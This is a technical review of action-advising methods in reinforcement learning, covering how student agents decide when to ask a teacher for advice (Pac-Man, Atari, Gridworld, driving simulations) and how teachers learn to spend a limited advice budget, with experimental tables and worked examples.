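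The paper is also inconsistent about how long mistake correcting lasted, giving 90 games in two places and 50 in another. The correct figure is almost certainly 90, because the paper elsewhere gives a 50-game difference between this rule and the joint rule, which lasted 140 games. The numbers of watched states also support 90. If mistake correcting had lasted 50 games, its 72,382 watched states would mean about 1,450 steps per game. Under the joint rule, the student called the teacher in roughly half of all states, so 64,711 watched states over 140 games imply no more than about 920 steps per game. Students with such similar scores are unlikely to have played games of such different lengths.

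In the experiments by Amir and colleagues, all the rules beat learning without advice, but apart from mistake correcting, none differed significantly from any other. The three student-initiated rules did about as well as early advising and importance advising, which are teacher-initiated. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that teacher-initiated rules are more effective. The teacher's advantage came from mistake correcting, where it knew both the importance of the state and the student's intended action, and watched long enough to wait for a mistake in an important state.

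The joint rule kept this advantage. Its students scored 18.5 points more on average than those taught by mistake correcting alone, which was statistically significant but too small to matter. The rule reduced the teacher's total attention by only 11%. The teacher looked at about 43% fewer states per game (462 instead of 804), but it stayed on call for 56% more games because it saw fewer of the student's mistakes and took longer to use up its advice. This would suit the person in the car, but it would be worse than constant watching for the expert in the laboratory.

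To test whether the student's choice of moments mattered, Amir and colleagues replaced Ask Important with a coin toss, so the student called the teacher in a random half of states. These students learned less, and the teacher had to watch more states over a longer period. The student's estimates of importance were therefore useful, even after only 100 games of practice.

### Why asking when uncertain failed

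Under the other two joint rules, students called the teacher when they were uncertain or in unfamiliar states. These students learned somewhat faster than students without advice, but significantly more slowly than those that called at random, and they took up more of the teacher's attention.

The invented states below show how this can happen. The teacher uses mistake correcting with the threshold of 200.

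| State | Teacher's range | Student's range | Ask Important | Ask Uncertain | Would the teacher correct a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ghost is close, and the student has learned to avoid ghosts | 300 | 80 | Calls | Doesn't call | Yes |
| An empty corridor | 10 | 5 | Doesn't call | Calls | No |
| Some food that the student overvalues | 40 | 70 | Calls | Doesn't call | No |
| A power pellet that the student undervalues | 250 | 20 | Doesn't call | Calls | Yes |

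In the corridor, the student's Q-values are close together because both moves are about equally good. The student asks for advice, the teacher decides not to give any, and the budget stays the same. This can happen thousands of times. But the student doesn't ask when the ghost is close, so the teacher can't advise it then.

The two kinds of error therefore have different consequences. An unnecessary call, like the one about the overvalued food, only makes the teacher look at one extra state, but the teacher can't make up for a call the student fails to make in an important state. A good calling rule for this scheme has to catch most of the important states, even if it also produces many false alarms. Ask Important did this well enough. Ask Uncertain often missed important states because it selects states with a narrow range, and Ask Unfamiliar missed them because a state can be new to the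 student without being important.

The last row shows that uncertainty can be the better signal when the student hasn't yet learned what matters. Ask Uncertain wasn't significantly worse than Ask Important when the student alone decided. Its poor results came from combining it with a teacher that advises only in important states.

Amir and colleagues didn't expect their result to hold for every task. In Pac-Man, as in driving, one wrong move can be disastrous. A robot mapping new territory can usually reverse a wrong move at once, so few states are important in this sense. They thought that uncertainty and unfamiliarity would probably be more useful there, but they didn't test such a task. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) had found that a student needed fewer demonstrations when it requested them in states where it lacked confidence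 than when a human teacher chose them. That student learned only by copying demonstrations, so it had nothing to copy in an unfamiliar state, whereas a reinforcement-learning student can find out by itself what happens there.

### Better students, gaps in experience and announced actions

The joint rule saved much more of the teacher's attention when the student started with a better policy. When the student had practiced for 300 games instead of 100, the saving rose from 7,671 watched states to 92,163, and the teaching period was only 10 games longer than with mistake correcting alone. The new saving exceeds the total number of states the teacher watched in the first experiment. The saving probably grew because a better student makes fewer important mistakes, so the budget lasts longer and a teacher that watches everything has to watch many more uneventful games. But advice also improved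 these students less, since they had less left to learn.

In another experiment, the student practised for 150 games in a maze without power pellets, the large dots that let Pac-Man eat ghosts, and then moved to the normal game. Without advice it didn't improve, because it had already learned to give little weight to the features connected with power pellets. With a teacher it improved quickly. The student needed advice to make any progress over the period tested, whereas most experiments in this literature measure how much sooner advice gets a student to a level it would probably reach anyway.

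Ask Important was still the best calling rule for these students, but Ask Unfamiliar did better than before. States near power pellets were unfamiliar because the student had rarely seen similar ones, and they also happened to be important. After 400 games, students using Ask Uncertain scored higher than those using Ask Unfamiliar, but they needed much more of the teacher's attention.

Amir and colleagues also tested students that don't announce their intended actions, so the teacher has to use importance advising instead of mistake correcting. These students learned significantly less, both when the teacher watched constantly and when the student called it. However, the teacher used up its budget sooner, so it had to watch fewer states.

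### A budget for watching

If the teacher's time is scarce, it makes sense to limit how many states the teacher watches. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) did this in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, using simulated driving and a game of finding a way through four rooms. They allowed each method 2,000 steps of the teacher's attention. A teacher that watches constantly reaches this limit after 2,000 training steps. A student that calls for help can train for much longer, because the steps it takes alone don't count toward the limit.

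Their method, AIM, also follows up Amir and colleagues' suggestion for future work that the student might learn which states are important from the teacher's responses. The expert watches the first two drives and corrects the student. The student learns from these corrections to score its own actions, with scores close to +1 where it would act differently from the expert and close to −1 where it would act the same. It calls the expert when the score of its intended action is above a threshold, initially set so that about 5% of its actions would qualify. The expert then stays in control until the two agree closely enough. The score also reflects likely disagreements a few steps ahead, so the student can call before it makes a mistake. When Cai and colleagues removed this feature, the success rate in driving fell from 82% to 57%.

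The table shows how often the trained students succeeded without help. The uncertainty-based methods measure how much several versions of the student's policy disagree. The next section covers this technique.

| Who decides when the expert steps in | Driving | Four rooms |
|---|---|---|
| The expert, watching constantly (two methods) | 61% and 62% | 20% and 34% |
| The student, when uncertain (two methods) | 60% and 58% | 38% and 42% |
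| The student, by predicted disagreement (AIM) | 82% | 63% |
| The expert's own performance | 84% | 78% |

When watching counts against the budget, the teacher that watches constantly loses its advantage. It did about as well as uncertainty-based asking in driving and worse in the four rooms. The AIM student did better than both, and in the four rooms it used only about 400 of its 2,000 steps. A fixed uncertainty threshold also has a problem that Ask Uncertain didn't reveal. In one driving example, a student using such a threshold didn't call the teacher when the car in front turned suddenly, but did call on a curve it could already handle.

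These students learned by imitating the expert and received no rewards, so the gains may not be the same size in action advising. The experts were trained networks that could take control immediately, whereas a person who had been doing something else would need time to see what was happening on the road. An interruption also counted for no more than any other watched step.

### When the teacher has other work

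Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019), in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, measured how much a robot's calls for feedback burden busy people. Twelve participants taught a robot to sort cups by colour while also copying out lists of words at another table. They judged the robot's actions as good or bad but didn't suggest actions. In one condition, they decided when to go over to the robot. In another, the robot called them at regular intervals. In the third, it called only if enough time had passed since the last call and no action in the current state had received more approval than disapproval.

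| Who decided when to check the robot | Words copied | Robot actions judged |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 77 | 5.8 |
| The robot, at regular intervals | 120 | 4.0 |
| The robot, when it lacked approved actions | 136 | 3.0 |

Participants copied 77% more words when the robot chose the moments to call them than when they had to decide for themselves. Regular calls alone accounted for most of this gain, raising the number of words from 77 to 120, and choosing the moments well added another 13%. The robot learned equally well in all three conditions, but it took only 12 actions in each, too few to show much difference. In a longer simulation of 100 sorting rounds, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues found that selective calls cut the number of judged actions from 185 with regular calls to 19 and raised the area under the learning curve by 11%.

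The joint scheme also depends on the teacher's judgement once the student calls it. In Pac-Man the teacher had accurate Q-values, but people are less reliable. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm and stepped in when they thought it was failing or making too little progress. They tended to intervene when the robot had stalled, which is a sensible time to help, but the action they chose was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, according to each task's reference Q-values. A student could therefore call such a teacher at the right moment and still receive advice no better than its own plan.

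With several students, the right moment to ask the teacher also depends on what the other students need. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) studied this in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, using a mathematical model in which AI agents work for one person and each agent lacks a piece of information. An agent can search for it, ask the person, or carry on with other parts of its task. The model has separate penalties for interrupting the person, for the time spent answering, and for delay. The question of when to ask is similar to the one in action advising, although these agents aren't learning a policy and the model assumes that every answer is correct.

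Wang and colleagues proved that no priority score based only on each agent's own situation can always identify the best question to answer first. In their example, task A is urgent but its agent will probably find the answer alone, while task B is less urgent and its agent probably won't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A's agent first. If a third agent needs an answer that only the person can give, the person should answer B's agent first, because A's agent will probably solve its own problem and leave the person free to help the third. All the asking rules in Pac-Man are scores of this kind, which is reasonable when one student has its own teacher but not when several students share one.

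They also found that an agent with other work to do may do better to ask earlier, because it can do that work while it waits. In one case where a search had a 50% chance of success, adding a single unit of other work raised the person's chance of having to answer from 50% to 75%, although the agent was no more uncertain. A Pac-Man student can't benefit this way, because its teacher responds at once and the game gives it no other work.

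## How can a deep-learning student tell when it needs advice?

In a small maze, a student can judge how well it knows a state by counting its visits, as Torrey and Taylor's students did in 2012. Counting stops working when the states are images. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sahir, Das and colleagues, 2022), the Atari students see four grayscale frames of 80 × 80 pixels at each step, or 25,600 numbers. If the ball in Pong moves one pixel to the left, the student is in a new state with a count of zero, even if it has seen thousands of nearly identical ones.

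Even where counting is possible, a count doesn't show whether the student's estimates have settled. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argued that counts can therefore lead to unnecessary requests. They wanted to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little experience and shrinks as the student gathers more. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment and never goes away. If an action gives a reward of 0 or 100 on the toss of a coin, a student that knows the odds still can't predict the next reward, and asking a teacher won't help.

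### Disagreement between value heads

Da Silva and colleagues called their method Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice, or RCMP. A deep Q-learning network normally ends in one output layer, which gives one Q-value per action. RCMP uses several output layers, called heads, and each gives its own full set of Q-values. The heads start with different random weights and can train on different random selections of past steps, so their estimates differ at first. As the student gains experience of a state, the heads' estimates for that state converge.

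For h heads and |A| actions, the student's uncertainty is the variance across heads, averaged over the actions:

μ(s) = (1/|A|) · Σ var[ Q₁(s, a), …, Q_h(s, a) ]

If μ(s) is above a threshold and some budget remains, the student asks the teacher and takes the advised action. Otherwise it acts on the average of the heads, with its usual exploration. Da Silva and colleagues used five heads and set the threshold at 0.11 in one task and 0.1 in the other.

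The invented states below have two actions and three heads. The fifth column is the range that Clouse's rule would use, calculated from the average Q-values.

| State | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Range of the averages | μ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar corridor | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| An unfamiliar junction | 2, 8 | 8, 2 | 5, 5 | 0 | 6 |
| A clear choice with an unknown payoff | 10, 9 | 4, 3 | 1, 0 | 1 | 14 |

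Unlike Clouse's rule, the variance can distinguish the corridor, where both moves are equally good, from the junction, where the student hasn't learned which is better. But the variance is highest in the last state, where all three heads rate the first action best and advice would probably change nothing. This can happen because μ measures how much the heads disagree about the actions' values, not about which action is best.

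### RCMP in Gridworld and Pong

The first test was a small Gridworld in which the student had to reach a goal without falling into holes. Any move made next to a hole carried a 25% risk of falling in. The teacher followed the optimal policy and could advise on at most 700 steps. Once the student asked for advice, it received advice until the episode ended. Over 200 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, RCMP beat random advice and no advice. It tied with importance advising but used less advice.

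The second test was Pong, played from the screen image for 3 million steps, with a trained agent as teacher. *Providing Uncertainty-Based Advice for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), a two-page account of the experiment, gives the cap as 10,000 pieces of advice. RCMP finished ahead of no advice, random advice and importance advising, again with less advice than the other advised students. Its lead over all of them appeared only after about 1.5 million steps, long after it had stopped requesting advice. Da Silva and colleagues attributed this delay to the need to learn a whole sequence of actions in Pong before the score improves.

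The Pong result is less certain than the Gridworld one. It comes from 20 repetitions, and the shaded bands around the learning curves are 60% confidence intervals, less than half as wide as the usual 95% intervals. A gap between two bands is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

In both tasks, RCMP stopped asking before using up its budget, while the random and importance rules used all of theirs. Stopping early saves advice if the student has learned the task. It also means the RCMP student got most of its advice early, and neither experiment included early advising as a baseline. The results therefore don't show whether the student needed to measure its uncertainty or would have done as well by asking for the same amount of advice at the start.

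### Reconciling RCMP with the Pac-Man results

Asking for advice when uncertain did badly in Amir and colleagues' joint scheme for Pac-Man. RCMP did better in 2020 partly because it measured uncertainty differently. The Pac-Man students treated a narrow range of Q-values as uncertainty, so they asked for advice in states like the corridor above. RCMP's students would stop asking there once their networks' heads agreed.

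The tasks also differed. Pac-Man has a few dangerous moments among many harmless ones, and its students had already practiced for 100 games before the teacher began advising them. RCMP's students started with no training, so they could use help in nearly every state.

The teachers also behaved differently. RCMP's teacher answers every request while the budget lasts, but the Pac-Man teacher refused requests from states it rated unimportant. Without that filter, asking when uncertain did about as well as importance advising in Pac-Man, as it did in Gridworld, so the two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Neither study ran both measures on the same task, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the better measure. RCMP was also never compared with mistake correcting, the rule that did best in Pac-Man.

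### Noise in the last layer

Another way to measure uncertainty needs only one set of Q-values. In an ordinary network layer, each weight is a single number. In a noisy layer, each weight is a mean plus random noise multiplied by a scale σ, and training adjusts both the mean and σ. Researchers introduced such layers to make agents explore. Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues (2018), in *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, used the noise to decide when to ask. If the last layer receives the features φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on, the variance of a Q-value is

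Var[Q(s, a)] = Σ σ²ᵢ · φᵢ(s)² + σ²_b

where σᵢ is the noise scale of the weight on feature i for that action, and σ_b is the noise scale of the constant term. With features 1 and 2, weight scales 0.3 and 0.1, and a constant-term scale of 0.2, the variance is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.17. The student uses the variance of the action with the highest Q-value, which is the one it is about to take. The formula needs no repeated sampling. However, training lowers σ where noise makes the student's errors worse, which isn't quite the same as where it has had more experience.

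Chen and colleagues also tried several heads, but they avoided the problem in the last row of the table by converting each head's Q-values into action probabilities and measuring disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is zero when all the heads give the same probabilities. It is about 0.45 at the unfamiliar junction and zero for the clear choice with an unknown payoff.

They compared both measures with two baselines, asking at every step until the budget ran out and asking at random. After each request, the teacher advised up to five actions in a row, and the students also trained to prefer the teacher's actions. The table gives the median number of training steps, in thousands, that 20 students needed to solve each task.

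| Task and type of network | No advice | Asking at once | Asking at random | Asking when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, several heads | 8 | 8 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Acrobot, several heads | 57 | 45 | 31 | 25 |
| Mountain Car, several heads | 210 | 170 | 100 | 85 |
| Lunar Lander, several heads | 260 | 310 | 217.5 | 205 |
| Cart-Pole, noisy layer | 13 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Acrobot, noisy layer | 114 | 73 | 55 | 8 |
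| Mountain Car, noisy layer | 190 | 295 | 170 | 230 |
| Lunar Lander, noisy layer | 355 | 500 | 160 | 47.5 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the student learned faster when it asked for advice while uncertain than when it asked at random. With several heads, most of the gain came from spreading the advice out, and choosing when to ask added a little more. With noisy layers, choosing when to ask cut learning time on Acrobot from 55,000 steps to 8,000 but slowed learning on Mountain Car.

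### Novelty from a random network

A student can also ask in states unlike those it has seen before. Random network distillation, introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), measures this with two extra networks. The target network G has random weights that never change, so it turns each state into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The predictor network Ĝ learns to reproduce that list for the states the student trains on. The novelty of a state is the remaining error:

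n(s) = ‖Ĝ(s) − G(s)‖²

The target's output is unrelated to the task and only gives the predictor something to learn. The predictor learns it best for the kinds of states it meets most often. The 2018 paper illustrates this with a predictor trained on images of handwritten zeros and one other digit, with the total number of images held fixed. The more examples of the other digit the training set included, the smaller the error on new images of that digit. A count would be zero for each of those new images, because none had appeared before.

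*Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced this measure to action advising in 2019 to replace visit counts. The target's output for a given state never changes, so chance events in the game don't keep the error high, as they can in methods that predict the next state.

### When the teacher arrives late

All of these measures fall as the student trains, whether or not it is learning anything useful. Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020) pointed out in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* that a student that settles on a poor policy before the teacher arrives therefore doesn't ask for advice. It has seen its usual states many times, and its Q-values there have stopped changing, so uncertainty and novelty are both low.

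They changed which states the predictor learns from. In their method, advice novelty, each step with some budget left runs as follows.

1. The student calculates the novelty n(s) of its current state.
2. It asks for advice with probability n(s)/η, up to a maximum of 1, where η is a threshold set in advance.
3. If it receives advice, the predictor trains once on that state.
4. If it doesn't ask, the predictor stays as it was.

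A state's novelty now falls only if the teacher has already given advice there. A state that the student has visited 10,000 times without advice still counts as new. Because the predictor trains on one state at a time, it also partly forgets states it hasn't trained on recently, and the student sometimes asks for advice in those states again.

The test was a 9 × 9 GridWorld with several rooms. The student had 50 steps to get from one room to a goal in another, each move had a one-in-ten chance of being replaced by a random one, and the only reward came at the goal. The student trained for 100,000 steps, and a teacher that knew the shortest path joined at step 25,000. Students that asked for advice based on advice novelty learned from the teacher with both a small and a large budget, while those that asked based on uncertainty or ordinary novelty failed to learn from it.

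When the teacher was present from the start, all three kinds of student did reasonably well on the small budget, but random advising was no better than no advice. Ilhan and colleagues explained that a student in this maze has to follow the teacher for many steps in a row to reach the goal. Random advising did much better in Chen and colleagues' experiments, perhaps partly because each request there returned several consecutive actions.

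With advice novelty, a student will use part of the budget in states where it already plays well if it has never had advice there. In five simplified Atari games with the teacher always present, this did no visible harm. At the budget for which Ilhan and colleagues tuned the methods, final scores averaged 20% higher with advice novelty than with early advising, 17% higher with ordinary novelty and 10% higher with uncertainty. The difference between the two kinds of novelty wasn't statistically significant in any of the games, so the case for advice novelty rests mainly on late teachers. A student using early advising also asks a late teacher for help, since the method ignores the student's condition, but it can't choose which states to get advice in.

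### Comparing the estimators

Most of these papers chose one measure and compared it with simpler rules. *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning* (Nuttall, 2022), a master's thesis, instead compared three measures within the RCMP framework. The first was the variance across an ensemble of separately trained networks. The second used dropout, measuring how much a network's output changes over repeated passes with random units switched off. The third used a variance network, which learns to predict both a Q-value and the spread of the training targets around it. That spread is meant to represent aleatoric uncertainty, which in theory is the wrong kind for deciding when to ask.

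The table shows the area under the learning curve, averaged over 15 runs with a budget of 2,000. Higher (less negative) values are better.

| Task | No advice | Ensemble | Dropout | Variance network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 1,166 | 1,254 | 1,212 | 1,463 |
| Acrobot | −15,176 | −12,857 | −13,959 | −11,154 |
| Mountain Car | −11,712 | −10,818 | −11,506 | −10,906 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,135 | 1,992 | 1,858 | 1,967 |

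The variance network was significantly better than the ensemble on Cart-Pole and Acrobot, and the two were about equal on the other tasks. Dropout did worst on every task. The variance network's success is surprising because these tasks have little randomness beyond the starting position. The variance it learned probably came mostly from the student's own Q-values, which serve as training targets and keep changing while the student learns, so it would still have indicated unfinished learning.

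With the same threshold, the measures also led the student to ask for advice at very different times. On Cart-Pole, the student used the whole budget in the first 25 episodes with dropout, but asked for almost no advice until episode 30 with the ensemble. With the variance network, it had used only 409 pieces of advice by episode 100. The dropout estimate kept rising even after the student had solved the task. Differences in score may therefore come partly from when each measure happened to cross the threshold.

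Nuttall also checked calibration, such as whether a 90% confidence interval contains the true value 90% of the time. None of the three measures was well calibrated for Q-values, and most of them underestimated the uncertainty. On Lunar Lander, the ensemble was much better calibrated than the variance network but scored about the same. To decide when to ask, a student mainly needs to rank states by uncertainty, and it can do that even with badly scaled estimates.

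Sahir and colleagues got less encouraging results for uncertainty-based asking. They put dropout in a second network, trained alongside the student, so that it wouldn't disturb the student's learning, and used that network's variance to time requests in five Atari games. Averaged over training, the scores were close to those of early advising in four games, for example 3,739 against 3,740 in Seaquest and 820 against 819 in Enduro. In Q*bert, students scored 874 when they asked under uncertainty and 780 with early advising, but 1,463 without any advice.

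### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on the measure, the network and the size of the rewards. Ilhan and colleagues tuned theirs separately for each simplified Atari game, and the best values for advice novelty ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. Nuttall tried 24 combinations of settings for each measure on each task, with 15 runs per combination. Each run had a budget of 2,000 pieces of advice, so tuning one measure for one task could use up to 720,000.

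A common alternative is to set the threshold from recent uncertainty values, as Zhang and colleagues did for their teacher and Chen and colleagues had done for students in 2018. In the Atari experiments of Sahir and colleagues, the student asked when its uncertainty was above the 70th percentile of recent values. A student using this rule will ask in roughly 30% of states until the budget runs out, even after it has mastered the task, because it will always be more uncertain in some states than in others. This may be one reason the Atari results were so close to those of early advising.

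Nuttall's version raises this percentage when the latest score is above the recent average and lowers it when the score is below. On Cart-Pole with dropout, this reduced the advice used by a third. On three tasks, scores were similar to those with a tuned fixed threshold. On Lunar Lander, the variance network's total rose from 1,967 to 3,227 and the ensemble's fell from 1,992 to 934, but the runs varied so much that neither change is reliable.

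### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Novelty and disagreement are closely related in theory. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that for infinitely wide networks, the expected error of random network distillation equals the variance of an ensemble up to a constant factor. Adjusting the threshold compensates for that factor. The proof assumes that both methods use the same kind of network and the same training states, and that the ensemble learns fixed targets. A Q-learning student's targets keep changing, so the two measures can still differ in practice.

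Novelty and value uncertainty can also differ because novelty concerns only the present state. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) calls random network distillation "myopic" for this reason. Suppose a student knows a corridor well but has never opened the door at the end. The corridor isn't novel, but the value of walking down it is uncertain because it depends on what is behind the door. The paper's method estimates this longer-range uncertainty with a single model, and in the limit of infinite network width, its estimate matches the variance of an ensemble of value functions.

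Other work tries to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses an ensemble in which each member predicts the whole distribution of future rewards instead of its average. Disagreement between the members gives the epistemic part, and the spread of their averaged distribution gives the aleatoric part. For the coin toss between 0 and 100, well-trained members would all predict the same wide distribution, so the student would have no reason to ask for advice. However, *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found that existing methods for estimating uncertainty with deep networks were still brittle across environments, and proposed ways to improve them.

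Even a perfect estimate would leave open whether asking is worthwhile. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, noted that a new state may need no advice if every plausible set of Q-values favors the same action. Their student predicts the answers it might receive and estimates how much each would improve its result. It asks only if

Δ − β ≥ c

where Δ is the average predicted improvement, β is a margin for error in that prediction, and c is the cost of a request.

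They tested this in BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds with written instructions, using small language models as fallible teachers. A student that asked whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold did worse than one that never asked, because its uncertainty was above the threshold in nearly every state and it followed too much bad advice. On the GoToObj task, a student using the new rule earned an average return about 0.03 higher than one that never asked. It made about 80 requests over 60 episodes, compared with about 3,400 for a student that always asked.

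Shihab and colleagues then gave other students the same number of requests. The new rule beat random timing in only one of four comparisons, and it was never significantly better than asking at the start of each episode. Its advantage came from asking rarely, with no clear evidence that it chose better states in which to ask. On the other task, GoToLocal, advice brought no measurable benefit, but the student still asked for it about 60 times.

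## Can a teacher learn how to spend its budget?

In Shihab and colleagues' experiments, the student asked for advice only when the expected improvement exceeded a threshold set by hand. Under a fixed budget, that threshold is the improvement the same piece of advice could bring if saved for later. Since 2014, researchers have tried to train teachers to learn from experience when to give advice and when to save it, instead of using a hand-tuned threshold.

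### The value of keeping a piece for later

Suppose that k steps of training remain, including the present one, and that the teacher has b pieces of advice left. Let g be the gain from advising now, and let V(b, k) be the total gain the teacher can expect if it uses b pieces as well as possible over k steps. If it advises, it can expect g + V(b − 1, k − 1). If it stays silent, it can expect V(b, k − 1). It should therefore advise only if

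g > V(b, k − 1) − V(b − 1, k − 1)

The right-hand side is the value of having one extra piece for the steps still to come.

For example, suppose a teacher has one piece of advice left, and the gain from advising at each step is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The teacher sees the current gain but not the later ones. With one step left, it should advise whatever the gain is, so its expected gain is 0.5. With two steps left, it should advise only if the current gain is above 0.5. That happens half the time, with an average gain of 0.75, and the other half of the time the teacher waits and expects 0.5. Its expected gain with two steps left is therefore 0.625, which becomes the threshold with three steps left. The same calculation gives an expected gain of about 0.695 with three steps left.

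| Steps left | Threshold, one piece left | Expected gain, one piece left | Threshold, two pieces left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.695 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.695 | 0.742 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.850 | 0.861 | 0.757 |

The threshold falls as time runs out, and it is lower when the teacher has more advice left. Importance advising and mistake correcting use a fixed threshold throughout training, and in this example the best fixed threshold does almost as well as a changing one. With one piece of advice and ten steps, a teacher that advises at once gains 0.5 on average, one that follows the table gains 0.86, and one that uses the best fixed threshold, about 0.73, gains 0.83. A learned teacher may therefore have little room to improve on a hand-made rule with a well-tuned threshold.

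### What changes when the student learns

In the example, advising at one step did not affect the gains at later steps. With a real student, advice changes which states come next and how useful later advice will be. Once a student has learned to run from ghosts, for instance, more advice to run does not help.

Advice can also make later advice more valuable. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) includes a test game in which a bird can either take one star at the start and then hit a wall, or get through the wall and collect two stars. The second route takes at least two pieces of advice, so the first piece is worth much more to a teacher whose budget allows a second.

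Shihab and colleagues proved that if the opportunities for advice and their values are fixed, taking the most valuable opportunities first means that a larger budget never gives a worse result. They noted that the proof doesn't cover a student in training, because each extra request changes the later states, the student's updates and the later opportunities to ask.

Nobody can calculate V(b, k) directly under these conditions, but a teacher can try to learn it by reinforcement learning. Its actions are to advise or to stay silent, and its state includes the student's situation and the remaining budget. The student is part of the teacher's environment and responds differently to the same Pac-Man position in game 5 and game 500. This breaks standard reinforcement learning's assumption that the environment's rules stay the same. The usual remedy is to add the student's progress, such as the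 number of games played, to the teacher's state. Progress describes the student only roughly, since two students can know very different things after 50 games.

The other difficulty is choosing the teacher's reward. It should reflect how much the student learns from a piece of advice, but the teacher never sees how the same student would have progressed without it.

### Learning from whole student lifetimes

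Zimmer, Viappiani and Weng (2014), in *Teacher-Student Framework*, rewarded the teacher for the student's results. One episode for the teacher was the whole training of one student, after which the teacher started again with a new one. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* lists four inputs to the teacher's decision:

- the student's current state
- the action the student has announced
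- the remaining budget
- the number of the student's current episode

The teacher received a modified version of the student's reward, plus a bonus when the student reached its goal in few steps. Tested on Mountain Car, the teacher did better than Torrey and Taylor's rules. Zimmer and colleagues also found a way for students to make better use of advice, which improved results in Torrey and Taylor's set-up.

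This reward reflects actual learning, since a student that has learned more collects more reward later. But it makes it hard to tell which individual decisions helped, because a good result in game 300 may depend on any of the hundreds of pieces of advice given before it. The bonus also has to suit the task. A bonus for reaching the hilltop quickly doesn't apply to Pac-Man, which has no hilltop.

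### Q-Teaching

In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas looked for a reward that would work in any task and arrive immediately. They started from the observation that if the student always obeys, a teacher giving advice is in effect playing the game itself and exploiting what it knows. When the teacher is silent, it lets the student explore. Ordinary reinforcement learning already has to balance exploration and exploitation, and the budget adds a limit on how often the teacher may exploit, which they called constrained exploitation. They also gave the example of a partly autonomous robot whose operator can take over the controls only a limited number of times.

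They judged a teaching policy by the value the student loses through its own choices, summed over the period until the student stops improving:

Σ [ max Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, student's action) ]

Here Q\* holds the Q-values the student will have once it has finished learning. The reasoning is that a limited amount of advice can't change how well a student eventually plays, so the ideal teacher is the same student after training. For example, a student that can't tell two situations apart gets no lasting benefit from advice that depends on the difference.

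These future Q-values aren't available during training, so the algorithm, Q-Teaching, uses the teacher's Q-values instead. The teacher keeps one set of Q-values for playing the game and another for deciding whether to advise. Each step runs as follows.

1. The teacher finds the best action, a\*, according to its playing Q-values, and a comparison action, â.
2. It uses its teaching Q-values to choose between advising and silence, with some random exploration.
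3. If it advises, its reward is Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, â). If it stays silent, its reward is 0.
4. It updates its teaching Q-values by the usual Q-learning rule. It can also keep improving its playing Q-values by watching the student.

The session ends when the budget runs out or when the student is expected to have stopped improving. In early tests, Fachantidis and colleagues also rewarded the teacher for not giving advice, but steps without advice were so much more common that their rewards far outweighed those for advice.

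The algorithm has two versions. In the first, â is the action the student has announced, so the reward is the teacher's estimate of how much its advice improves on that action. In the second, â is the worst action available, so the student doesn't have to announce anything, and the reward is the range of the teacher's Q-values, which importance advising compares with its threshold. The second version is therefore importance advising with a learned threshold. As in the rule derived above, the teacher advises if the importance of the state exceeds the reward the teacher expects from saving that piece of advice for later. This expected reward can change with the remaining budget and the student's progress.

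The immediate reward makes learning faster, but it doesn't account for how the advice affects the student later. The teacher earns the same amount whether the student remembers the advice or needs it again in the next game.

### Results in Pac-Man

Fachantidis and colleagues trained each learned teacher for 500 sessions and compared it with the hand-made rules, using the same advice source for all. The table gives the average score over 1,000 training games and the game in which the budget ran out. The budget was probably 1,000 pieces of advice, as in the paper's other experiments.

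| Teacher | Student announces its action | 16-feature student: score | Budget lasted | 7-feature student: score | Budget lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmer and colleagues' method | Yes | 2,145 | 17 games | 3,218 | 8 games |
| Q-Teaching, worst action | Yes | 2,103 | 31 games | 3,235 | 13 games |
| Mistake correcting | Yes | 2,086 | 20 games | 3,430 | 240 games |
| Q-Teaching, announced action | Yes | 2,062 | 4 games | 3,221 | 11 games |
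| Q-Teaching, worst action | No | 2,048 | 4 games | 3,116 | 12 games |
| Importance advising | No | 2,027 | 10 games | 3,162 | 30 games |
| Early advising | No | 1,910 | 2 games | 3,113 | 2 games |
| No advice | – | 1,485 | – | 3,080 | – |

With 16-feature students, learning when to advise helped slightly. Zimmer and colleagues' method scored highest, 59 points above mistake correcting. But even early advising raised the score by 425 points, so most of the improvement came from having advice at all.

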